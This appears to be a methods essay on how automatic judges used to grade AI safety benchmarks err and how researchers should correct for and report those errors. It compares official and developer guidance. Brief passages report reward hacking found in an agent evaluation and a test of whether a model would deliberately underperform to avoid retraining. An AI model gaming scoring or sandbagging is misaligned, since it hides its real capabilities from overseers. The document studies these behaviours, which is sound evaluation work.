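Rewording the judge prompt can change results substantially. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to grade six models' responses to the 400 HarmBench requests. Depending on the prompt, the judge flagged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses, but only between 3.2% and 5.2% of GPT-4.1's. Half of the prompts asked the judge to assess each claim in a response separately and half asked for one overall assessment, but this difference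 mattered less than small changes in wording. DeepSeek V3's rate was 21.1% when the prompt told the judge to evaluate responses "using claim-level decomposition" and 35.1% when it told the judge to decompose and evaluate them "at the claim level".

Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set. Their flagged rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. A paper about dangerous information could leave those requests out, and its flagged rate would probably depend much less on the prompt's wording.

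When the judge and the prompt change together, it is hard to tell which one caused a difference in the results. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models, and GLM-5 received the four that produce the most flags. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of responses on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 7.9%. This doesn't show that GLM-5 is stricter, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged about 17% of responses with those same four prompts in the main experiment. Researchers should run every judge with every prompt, or change only one of them at a time.

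Repeated grading provides a baseline for the other analyses, because some verdicts change even when the instructions don't. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Yorke ran the judge at least twice under each of the eight combinations of three instruction choices. Rerunning the default instructions moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts.

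Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes compared with the default. To find how much of this the new instructions explain, Yorke subtracts the average of the two rerun rates:

26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 6.7 points

About three quarters of the apparent effect was therefore ordinary variation between runs. The two models were nearly tied, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in most safety papers, but the same subtraction can be used with any judge.

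The remaining three analyses need no new judge calls. If labellers used a scale, like the five levels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers can also change the level at which a human rating counts as a violation without collecting new labels. Model A's violation rate is 10% under the usable-harm standard and 16% under the willingness standard. These figures measure different things, so a paper should report each under its own name instead of treating the gap as uncertainty.

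A judge's rating scale can have the same effect as a change of threshold. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared judges' toxicity ratings with human ones. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, ratings from judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 were 0.31 points too high on average. This is probably because zero looks like "neutral" when it is only the midpoint.

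### Correcting each variant before comparing

The flagged rate can vary between judges without making the violation rate uncertain. A stricter judge usually has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR, and the correction accounts for both. The successor to Model A's judge flagged 13% of responses and the original flagged 18%, but the corrected rates were 9.9% and 10.0%.

Researchers should therefore also run every variant of the judge on the calibration sample and compare the corrected rates. If two corrected rates differ by much more than chance would explain, at least one variant's measured error rates probably do not apply to the responses under test. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the rate differs between prompts but not whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth.

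Even an accurate judge needs this check when violations are rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models decide whether answers to very hard exam questions were correct. The judge's design hardly affected accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, but it did affect the direction of the errors. Switching models changed the share of errors that were wrongly accepted answers by up to 56.1 percentage points. With 3.5% of verdicts wrong, that shift would change the share of accepted answers by about 4 points (0.035 × 0.561 × 2, because each error that changes direction counts twice). Four points would matter little if the violation rate were 50%, but would be twice a rate of 2%.

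### Agreement and disagreement between judges

Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right, because judges often make the same mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's accuracy figure partly depends on such agreement. They tested 60 judge designs on 600 answers, and when at least 90% of the designs gave an answer the same verdict, they used that verdict as the correct label. This settled 553 of the labels, and the researchers resolved the other 47 by hand. Any mistake that nearly all the judges made would therefore have counted as a correct verdict. Such mistakes were probably rare here because the judges could see the verified answer to each question, but a safety judge has no answer key to check against.

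Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because if two judges give different verdicts on a response, one of them must be wrong by the human standard. Model A's judge and its successor disagreed on 35 of the 500 responses, so researchers know before anyone has labelled a response that the two judges made at least 35 errors together, and that one of them made at least 18.

Researchers should compare the agreement between judges with the agreement between reruns of one judge. In Yorke's data, kappa was 0.44 to 0.55 between different judges and 0.76 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1.

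If people have graded some of the responses too, a regression can show where a judge departs from them. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The framework relates each score to who graded the response and which model wrote it. For yes-or-no verdicts, a simple version is

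log-odds of a flag = baseline + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect

The log-odds of a rate *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). The grader effect measures how much stricter the judge is than people, and the last term measures how much that strictness changes from one model to another. Suppose people would find violation rates of 10% for Model A and 11.4% for Model B. The judge flags 18% and 12%, which are higher by 0.68 and 0.06 in log-odds. The difference of 0.62 suggests that the judge treats the two models differently, as its FPRs of 10% and 2% also show.

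Researchers can add terms to the model for response length, for individual responses or for several judges at once. The method is Bayesian and gives an interval for every effect, which helps to distinguish a consistently strict judge from an erratic one. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate it on simulated data, so their examples don't show how real judges behave.

### Choosing the analyses in advance

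Zhang's results show why researchers should choose their analyses in advance. A team that wanted DeepSeek V3 to look safe could report 13.3%, a team promoting a new attack could report 37.5%, and each could defend its prompt. Researchers should write down the main analysis and the alternatives before grading the test responses, and report all of them. Yorke recommends a small set of plausible alternatives, each with an unchanged repeat. Researchers can add analyses later if they say which ones they added.

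Leaving out some of the planned analyses is as misleading as choosing the main one after seeing the results. If a conclusion fails under three of ten alternative analyses and a paper reports only the other seven, every reported result is accurate, but readers will think the conclusion is more robust than it is.

The most thorough approach is to run every combination of choices, which is called a multiverse analysis. Yorke describes it as a response to studies such as one in which 70 teams analysed the same brain scans and reached divergent findings. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three judges, three wordings, two thresholds, two human standards and two rules for unreadable verdicts give 72 results per model, but only a new judge or wording requires new grading. Running each of the nine judge-wording pairs three times makes 27 runs, or 18,900 verdicts for Model A's 500 responses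 and 200 calibration responses.

The share of combinations that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true. If 54 of the 72 results support it, adding another lenient prompt could change that share without any new evidence about the model. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to reworded prompts, limits its conclusions about sensitivity to the five wordings it tested, because they are a fixed set and not a random sample.

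### A tipping-point analysis

Testing a list of alternative assumptions can miss the one that would have changed the result. In a tipping-point analysis, researchers instead calculate how wrong an assumption would have to be for the conclusion to fail.

Suppose that a paper claims Model A's violation rate is above 5%. The judge's FPR is the main source of doubt, so the calculation keeps the flagged rate at 18% and the TPR at 90% and lets the FPR vary. The claim holds if

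(0.18 − FPR) ÷ (0.90 − FPR) > 0.05

Multiplying both sides by 0.90 − FPR gives 0.18 − FPR > 0.045 − 0.05 × FPR. This simplifies to 0.95 × FPR < 0.135, so the FPR must be below 14.2%. For a flagged rate *p* and a claimed minimum *c*, the general formula is

tipping-point FPR = (*p* − *c* × TPR) ÷ (1 − *c*)

The measured FPR of 10% is below the tipping point, so the best estimate supports the claim. But this estimate comes from 10 false alarms in 100 acceptable responses, and its exact 95% interval runs from 4.9% to 17.6%, so the claim is not secure. The interval for the corrected rate, 2.1% to 17.9%, also includes rates below 5%. The tipping point shows which assumption makes the claim insecure and how precisely researchers need to know it.

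The TPR has little effect here. The tipping point would be 13.7% if the judge caught every violation and 15.3% if it caught only 70%. The flagged rate matters more. If it were 14.6%, the lower end of its interval, the tipping point would fall to 10.6%.

More labels could make the claim secure. If the measured FPR stayed at 10%, about 300 labelled acceptable responses would bring the top of its interval just below 14.2%. Raising the bottom of the corrected rate's interval to 5% would take about 650, because that interval also includes uncertainty in the flagged rate.

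The same calculation can also be used to compare models. If Model A's violation rate is 10%, Model B's rate is lower only if the judge flags more than 3.3% of Model B's acceptable responses. The judge flagged 2 of 100 such responses, with an exact interval of 0.2% to 7.0%, so it is still unclear which model has the lower violation rate.

A tipping point is also useful when a paper has no human labels. The paper can state that its claim requires an FPR below 14.2%, and readers can judge whether that is plausible. The HarmBench classifier's FPR was 16% in Gao's data, so readers would have good reason to doubt the claim if the paper used a similar judge.

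### The case for each place

Lack of space is the main reason to put sensitivity analyses in an appendix. ICML limits the main body of a submission to eight pages in 2026, and NeurIPS (2026), another machine learning conference, allows nine. Both allow one more page for accepted papers, and neither counts appendices towards the limit. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews submissions for computational linguistics conferences, allows four pages for short papers.

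Large tables also make a paper harder to read. Zhang's main table has 72 rates for six models. A paper with ten models and 72 combinations would have 720 results, most of them nearly identical, and readers could easily miss the few that matter.

The main argument against putting material in an appendix is that many people will not read it. NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read supplementary material. ICML expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, according to its *LLM Policy*. ICML therefore instructs authors to put anything critical to evaluating the paper in the main body.

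Later readers may see only the headline number. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images as well as text, repeats scores from many papers without regrading the responses. It mentions where a paper used an automatic judge and warns that the scores may not be comparable, but a less careful writer will copy only what is printed beside the number.

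ACL Rolling Review requires a limitations section and does not count it towards the page limit, but authors can't save space by putting a sensitivity analysis there. The submission checklist allows only discussion in that section, with no new experiments, figures or analysis. NeurIPS tells reviewers that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations, which may reassure authors who worry that an unfavourable analysis will count against them.

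It is reasonable to put most sensitivity analyses in the appendix and keep in the main text the few that change what a paper can claim. The main text should give the judge's name and version, its error rates with the label counts, the number of responses per model, and the interval. It should also include any analysis that changes a ranking, the sign of a difference, or a decision about a threshold. The prompts, the tables of judge verdicts against human labels, and the full set of results can go in the appendix, as long as one sentence in the main text gives the range of the results.

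### Applying the rule

| Case | What the alternative changes | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Model A graded by the successor judge | Corrected rate of 9.9% instead of 10.0% | Appendix |
| DeepSeek V3 under Zhang's 12 prompts | Flagged rate from 13.3% to 37.5%, always the highest of the six models | Appendix, with the range in the main text |
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same prompts | GLM-5 has the higher rate under nine prompts, the lower under two, and the same under one | Main text |
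| GPT-4.1 mini in Yorke's three unchanged runs | 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models | Main text |
| Model A tested against a 20% limit, with 20 unreadable verdicts counted as violations | Flagged rate of 22% instead of 18%, so a pass becomes a fail if the judge's error rates stay the same | Main text |

The DeepSeek case shows why the sentence about the range is necessary. DeepSeek V3 is the least safe of the six models under every prompt, so a paper could claim that much without the range. But readers will also remember the rate, and without the range they could take either 13.3% or 37.5% as settled. Zhang's claim that MiniMax M2 is reliably the safest model is weaker, because MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 swapped places between prompts in about half of the simulated resamples of the data.

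Applied literally, the rule could fill a paper about a long leaderboard with trivial reversals. When many models are within two points of their neighbours, almost any alternative analysis will change some ranking. Fiedler adds that near-ties are fragile even after correction, because a small remaining bias can produce a false winner. Authors with such a leaderboard should sort the models into a few groups instead of claiming an exact order. The main text then needs to report only changes that move a model from one group to another.

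Where an analysis belongs also depends on how the paper uses the verdicts. Yorke's accuracy-first instructions changed about a quarter of the outcomes but moved the overall score by half a point. That result can go in the appendix of a paper that reports the score. If a paper releases the individual verdicts as training data, or lists the prompts a model failed, readers need to see the result in the main text.

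Results in the appendix should also match those in the main text. About 4.6% of the verdicts in Zhang's experiment were unreadable. Zhang tests three ways of handling them in an appendix and concludes that the choice makes little difference. But GLM-5's range across the prompts is 6.4 points in the appendix's baseline and 18.6 in the main table, so readers can't tell whether the check applies to the main results. Authors can catch such mismatches by repeating the main result in the first row of every appendix table.

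### A write-up for Models A and B

Suppose that the judge in the running example is called ExampleJudge 1.0. A weak abstract might say:

> Model A is 50% more harmful than Model B, giving harmful responses to 18% of prompts compared with 12% (*p* < 0.001).

The arithmetic is right, but these are flagged rates and the *p*-value ignores the judge's errors, which are large enough to reverse the order of the models. A sound abstract sentence would be:

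> After correcting for the judge's errors on each model, we estimate violation rates of 10.0% for Model A (95% interval 2.1% to 17.9%) and 11.4% for Model B (7.0% to 15.7%), so we cannot tell from these data which model is safer.

The table in the main text needs one row for each model:

| Model | Responses | Flagged by judge | Violations flagged (TPR) | Acceptable responses flagged (FPR) | Corrected violation rate (95% interval) |
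|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 90 (18.0%) | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10.0% (2.1% to 17.9%) |
| B | 500 | 60 (12.0%) | 90 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 11.4% (7.0% to 15.7%) |

Its caption should let someone who sees only the table understand it:

> We estimated violation rates for models A and B on the same 500 prompts, with one response per prompt. A violation is a response that gives usable help with a harmful request. ExampleJudge 1.0 graded all responses, and we applied the Rogan–Gladen correction with separate error rates for each model. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of prompts and the limited number of human labels, but not from the choice of judge. B's corrected rate is 1.4 points higher than A's (95% interval −7.6 to 10.3), although its flagged rate is lower.

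One sentence in the results can cover the alternative analyses for Model A:

> In two analyses we chose in advance, Model A's corrected rate was 9.9% with a newer judge and 16% when we counted every attempt to help as a violation.

The limitations section can then state the main remaining weakness:

> Model A's violation rate could be below 5%. For that to be true, the judge would have to flag more than 14.2% of Model A's acceptable responses, and our labels are compatible with a rate as high as 17.6%.

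ACL Rolling Review's rules allow the limitations section to discuss an analysis but not introduce one, so the tipping-point calculation behind that sentence would have to appear in the results or an appendix.

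## What current guidance asks for and what developers report

In 2026, governments and AI developers published several guides to evaluating language models. They generally recommend that people check an automatic judge, but offer much less advice on what to do with the errors they find. Four of the guides come from an international network of government institutes, the Canadian government, Anthropic and OpenAI. None of the four requires authors to report a judge's TPR and FPR or to correct the flagged rate.

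### Official guidance

The *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) covers automatic judges in the most detail. The Network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. The guide is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test other companies' models) and assumes that they use existing tests.

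The Network tells evaluators to treat automatic grading as a deliberate choice, because it can lead them to test whatever a machine can score easily. Evaluators who use a judge should validate it against human judgements on a representative sample. They may also use several judges or rubrics, measure agreement between them, and apply prediction-powered inference (PPI).

The advice on sampling is good because an evaluator who validates the judge on a random sample has already collected the labels that PPI++ requires.

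The guide tells evaluators to check the grader's "bias and calibration", which is the closest it comes to requiring an error rate. It doesn't tell them to publish what they find or adjust the result. A team could follow the guide by validating Model A's judge and still report only an unadjusted rate of 18%.

The Network also says that using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model ensures that evaluators compare only the outputs. A shared judge helps but can't ensure this, as the comparison of Models A and B showed.

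The guide is stronger on procedure. Evaluators should adjust prompts and other parts of the protocol using data that is not used for the final results. This applies to the judge's prompt too, because the Network counts scoring as part of the protocol. Evaluators should also keep the judge's logs. The glossary describes preregistration, which means settling the methods before collecting data, as best practice.

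Much of this advice builds on NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's guide cites material from as late as May but still refers to the initial draft. Authors who follow NIST AI 800-2 should therefore say which version they used. NIST also asked commenters which of its practices were established and which were emerging, so the draft is weak evidence of what the field already does.

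Canada's guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It recommends that evaluators publish the judge's prompt and model version, the extent of human auditing, and confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. It also recommends that they disclose their relationship with the model's developer.

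ISED recognises that a judge's systematic mistakes can push a result in one direction, and says that human spot checks can catch and correct them. Small checks often miss the less common kind of error. If people read 20 of the 410 responses that Model A's judge did not flag, they would have a 78% chance of seeing none of its five misses. Fixing only the verdicts they review would also barely change the result. A random check of 20 of the 500 responses would find about two mistakes on average, and reversing those verdicts would lower the flagged rate from 18% to about 17.7%. To correct the result, researchers need to estimate the error rates from the checked responses and apply them to the rest.

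The intervals that ISED recommends describe a different source of uncertainty, the choice of questions. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. This is the range to expect if other evaluators used similar questions and every grade were right. If a judge instead accepted 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the corrected score would be (0.83 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80, or 91%, above the top of the interval.

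ISED also warns readers not to assume that a model scoring 87 is better than one scoring 83 when their intervals overlap. That caution makes sense with 100 questions, but overlap is a poor general test. With 1,000 separate questions per model, the intervals would still overlap, at 80.6% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, but the interval for the difference, 0.9 to 7.1 points, would exclude zero.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity normally means a result is correct for the conditions of the test, and external validity means it also holds outside them.

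A fixed judge can meet the reproducibility requirement and still fail on internal validity, because it repeats its errors. A developer could use the judge's TPR and FPR as evidence of internal validity, but a flagged rate alone would be weak evidence. This is an inference from the Code's general requirement, not from an explicit mention of those rates.

### Safety tests outside the Network's scope

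The Network's guide mainly covers capabilities. It excludes safeguard testing, including automated checks of refusals. It also excludes most questions specific to AI agents, as well as propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Attack success rates come from safeguard testing and deception rates come from propensity evaluations, so the guide does not formally cover the results that safety papers most often publish.

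It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't help an evaluator who has validated a judge and found errors decide what the flagged rate means. A safety paper can use the validation procedure, but it needs another source for how to correct for those errors and word its claim.

Evaluators can still reasonably apply much of the guide to safety tests, because comparing a judge with people works the same way whether the judge grades knowledge or harm. But a judge's errors come closer to cancelling out at a capability score near 50% than at a low violation rate, so advice that is adequate for many capability tests can leave a large error in a safety result.

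### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, says that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports three priorities from the post: defining the measure before testing, validating AI graders against human judgement, and reporting uncertainty.

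Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that the post also covers judges' known weaknesses: they may overlook harmful information, favour longer responses or prefer models from the same company. For example, a judge might pass a response that contains harmful instructions because it also contains a warning. Such mistakes lower the TPR and make a model look safer than it is.

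Business Standard adds that Anthropic tests whole conversations and fails a model if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This catches harm that appears only after several messages, but each reply is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge has an FPR of 2% per reply and its errors are independent, it would wrongly fail about 18% of acceptable ten-reply conversations. A paper that reports the share of conversations that failed should therefore give the judge's TPR and FPR measured on whole conversations.

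Anthropic gave more specific advice in August 2026, when it launched a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* says that researchers should calibrate graders against expert labels, report the agreement, and read a sample of transcripts. It suggests splitting a complex judgement into several pass-or-fail questions and considering a different model as the grader. The common problems it lists include "Circular AI-as-judge", where a model grades itself or a related model.

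Reporting how often the judge agrees with people is better than reporting no human check, but the agreement rate can be hard to interpret. Business Standard reports that a model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests how well models judge proposals for safety research. Whether that rate is poor depends on how often the researchers would agree with one another.

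The wellbeing guidance is unusual in suggesting sample sizes. Anthropic recommends at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler tests with a single message. The table applies these numbers to an 18% flagged rate and the judge from Model A's example, with its errors measured on 100 violations and 100 acceptable responses:

| Distinct items | Margin for the flagged rate | Margin for the corrected rate |
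|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 7.5 points | ± 11.5 points |
| 500 (Model A) | ± 3.4 points | ± 7.9 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.4 points | ± 7.3 points |

Most of the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the human labels, but the guidance sets no minimum number of them. A research team could use the suggested 1,000 items and still know too little about its judge to tell whether the violation rate was 5% or 15%.

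Anthropic also wants evaluations to measure both harmful help and unnecessary refusals. The harmless requests in such a test can also help check the judge. Most replies to them should be acceptable, so if the judge flags many as harmful, it probably has a high FPR. Researchers would still need labels on replies to harmful requests, which are harder to grade.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concentrates on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and other software that let a model carry out a task. It asks evaluators to state whether a result measures capability, tests safeguards or compares models. For a safeguard test, it asks them to describe the safeguards, the attack and the effort allowed. The playbook contains little about how to decide whether a response was a violation, although it asks for the scoring method when models are compared. It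 leaves propensity evaluations for later work.

Human review can substantially change an automatic score. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some apparent successes came from reward hacking, which means exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. OpenAI reports that removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

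This doesn't find what the scorer missed, just as labelling only the responses that a safety judge flags doesn't find what the judge missed. OpenAI separately warns that broken tasks, including ones with unfair scoring, can make a model look less capable than it is. Reviewers therefore need to sample apparent failures too.

The playbook also includes a useful control. Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when high scores might lead to retraining or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but a review of its reasoning found at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples.

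If the same grader reviewed both groups, the 0% suggests that false alarms do not explain the 52%. A judge with an FPR of 10% would have flagged about one in ten control samples even if none showed any awareness. The 52% could still be too low, because the control does not measure how many real cases the grader missed. Readers would need the grader's identity and TPR to estimate by how much, but OpenAI describes the grading only as a review of reasoning traces.

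### The guides compared

The table covers the four guides that give specific advice on running or reporting evaluations:

| | The Network | ISED | Anthropic, wellbeing guidance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge identity | Record scoring settings and keep judge logs | Publish the judge's prompt and version | Consider a different model from those under test | Report the scoring method in comparisons |
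| Human validation | Compare with people on a representative sample | Disclose how people audited the verdicts | Calibrate against expert labels and report agreement | Review samples for known problems in every assessment |
| TPR and FPR | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Corrected rate | PPI is optional | No requirement | No requirement | Adjust for reward hacking when needed |
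| Intervals | Report standard errors or intervals | Include in almost all evaluations | No specific request | No specific request |
| Sample size | Use power analysis where possible | No minimum | At least 100 conversations or 1,000 single-message items | No minimum |
| Logs and data | Keep full logs of the task and the judge | Share sensitive details only with suitable recipients | Release enough for others to reproduce the result | Include supporting evidence, subject to security limits |
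| Placement | No specific advice | Adapt the detail to the audience | No specific advice | Discuss threats to validity alongside headline scores |

A report that followed all the guides would be much better than one that followed any single guide. It would name the judge, compare it with experts on a representative sample, give an interval, and discuss the judge's problems beside the main score. It could still omit the judge's TPR and FPR, although reporting both with their counts would add only a sentence.

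The guides in the table differ partly because they have different purposes. ISED wrote about disclosure for evaluations in general, while Anthropic wrote for researchers designing a particular kind of test. The absence of a measure from a guide therefore doesn't show that the publisher considers it unimportant. But an author who uses any one of these guides as a complete checklist will miss something that a safety result graded by an automatic judge needs.

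### What developers publish

Anthropic's description of its own testing differs from its advice to grant applicants. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* that its models grade Claude's responses, with human review as an additional check. When one Claude model grades another, the judge and the model under test belong to the same family, which the wellbeing guidance lists as a problem.

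Human review can reduce the problem, depending on how many verdicts people check and whether they include responses that the judge passed. These details matter because judges' preference for their own model family could produce a gap as large as the one between Models A and B. In Williams and colleagues' medical study, that preference had an odds ratio of at most 1.66. By a rough calculation, a preference of that size in safety verdicts would lower a flagged rate of 18% to about 12%. Safety judges may show a smaller or larger preference, so developers should measure it by having people label responses from both families.

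Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an interval of ±0.16 points around its harmless response rate, which is good practice. But the share of harmful responses was only 3.66%, so the grader's false alarms matter. If the grader had the error rates of the judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (TPR 99.2%, FPR 2.3%), the corrected rate would be

(0.0366 − 0.023) ÷ (0.992 − 0.023) = 1.4%

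This is less than half the published figure and far outside its interval. The calculation shows how sensitive the result is to the grader, but it does not measure the real grader's accuracy. A higher TPR and FPR on these responses would give a different figure.

The interval is so narrow that it seems to cover only sampling error. If ±0.16 is a 95% margin and the FPR is 2.3%, measuring the FPR that precisely would take about 35,000 human-labelled acceptable responses, or about 9,000 if ±0.16 is one standard error. A developer that had labelled that many would have good reason to report the counts beside the result.

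Readers need sample sizes to interpret reported differences between models. For example, Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view "slightly less often" than Sonnet 5 through the API, in 41.4% of cases compared with 45.7%. Even with a perfect grader, reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 2,080 separate prompts per model, though using the same prompts for both models could reduce that number. With far fewer prompts, "slightly less often" would describe the results of this test but would be weak evidence of a general difference.

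The result was reversed on claude.ai, the consumer service, where Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other views in 60.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 52.9%. Anthropic notes that the system prompt there includes an instruction to engage even-handedly with different viewpoints. Readers therefore need to know the deployment setting as well as the model and judge. A calibration sample drawn from API responses might not give the judge's correct error rates for claude.ai, because the system prompt changes the responses the judge grades.

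Comparisons between successive models raise the same problem when a developer changes its judge. OpenAI has warned readers not to compare scores directly across system cards. METR offers a better way to handle a change in the test. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its tasks and moved to new evaluation software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup. A developer with a new judge could similarly regrade its stored responses.

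### What research papers publish

Three safety papers from 2026 illustrate better and worse ways to report a human check. They are examples, so they can't show how common each practice is. The FPR intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the papers' figures:

| Paper | Human-labelled responses | Result for a judge | 95% interval for FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Do Model Internals Help?* | 624, labelled by one of the paper's authors | Missed 0.8% of violations, FPR 2.3% | 1.1% to 5.0% |
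| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100, majority vote of three experts | GPT-4 missed 13.2% of violations, FPR 4.8% | 1.7% to 13.3% |
| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | 200 | GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% | Cannot be calculated from agreement alone |

The first two papers report enough to correct a flagged rate. Suppose each judge flagged 10% of a new model's responses, and the measured error rates applied to them. The corrected rate would be about 8% with the judge from *When Do Model Internals Help?* and 6% with GPT-4. Varying only the FPR across its interval would give 5% to 9% for the first judge and zero to just under 10% for GPT-4. A sample of 100 labels can identify a bad judge, but it leaves the estimate of a low violation rate very uncertain.

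The second paper has better evidence for each label because three experts voted on it. The first paper's larger sample gives narrower intervals, but those intervals don't account for mistakes by its one labeller.

In the third paper, GPT-4o-mini and the human labels differed on 14 of the 200 responses, so the judge's flagged rate on that sample could be up to 7 points too high or too low. Authors who have calculated agreement already have the four counts that would show the size and direction of the error, so they can print them without more labelling.

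*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review from January 2026, found that 79% of benchmarks reduced safety to a binary pass-or-fail rate. It argues that this ignores severity and treats observed frequencies as if they were calibrated probabilities. It also warns that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

The judge's TPR can also vary with the severity of the violation. Suppose 10 of Model A's 50 violations were severe and the other 40 minor. The judge missed five violations. If all five were severe, its TPR would be 50% for severe violations and 100% for minor ones, but still 90% overall. Researchers who make a claim about severe harm should label enough severe cases to report the judge's TPR for them separately.

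In June 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their test results showed that a model's dangerous capabilities were limited. The criticism was about capability tests, especially those for biological threats, and the companies' reports have changed since then. A safety result graded by an automatic judge needs a similar explanation. If a developer says that 3.66% of responses were harmful, it should show how it got that number from the grader's flags.
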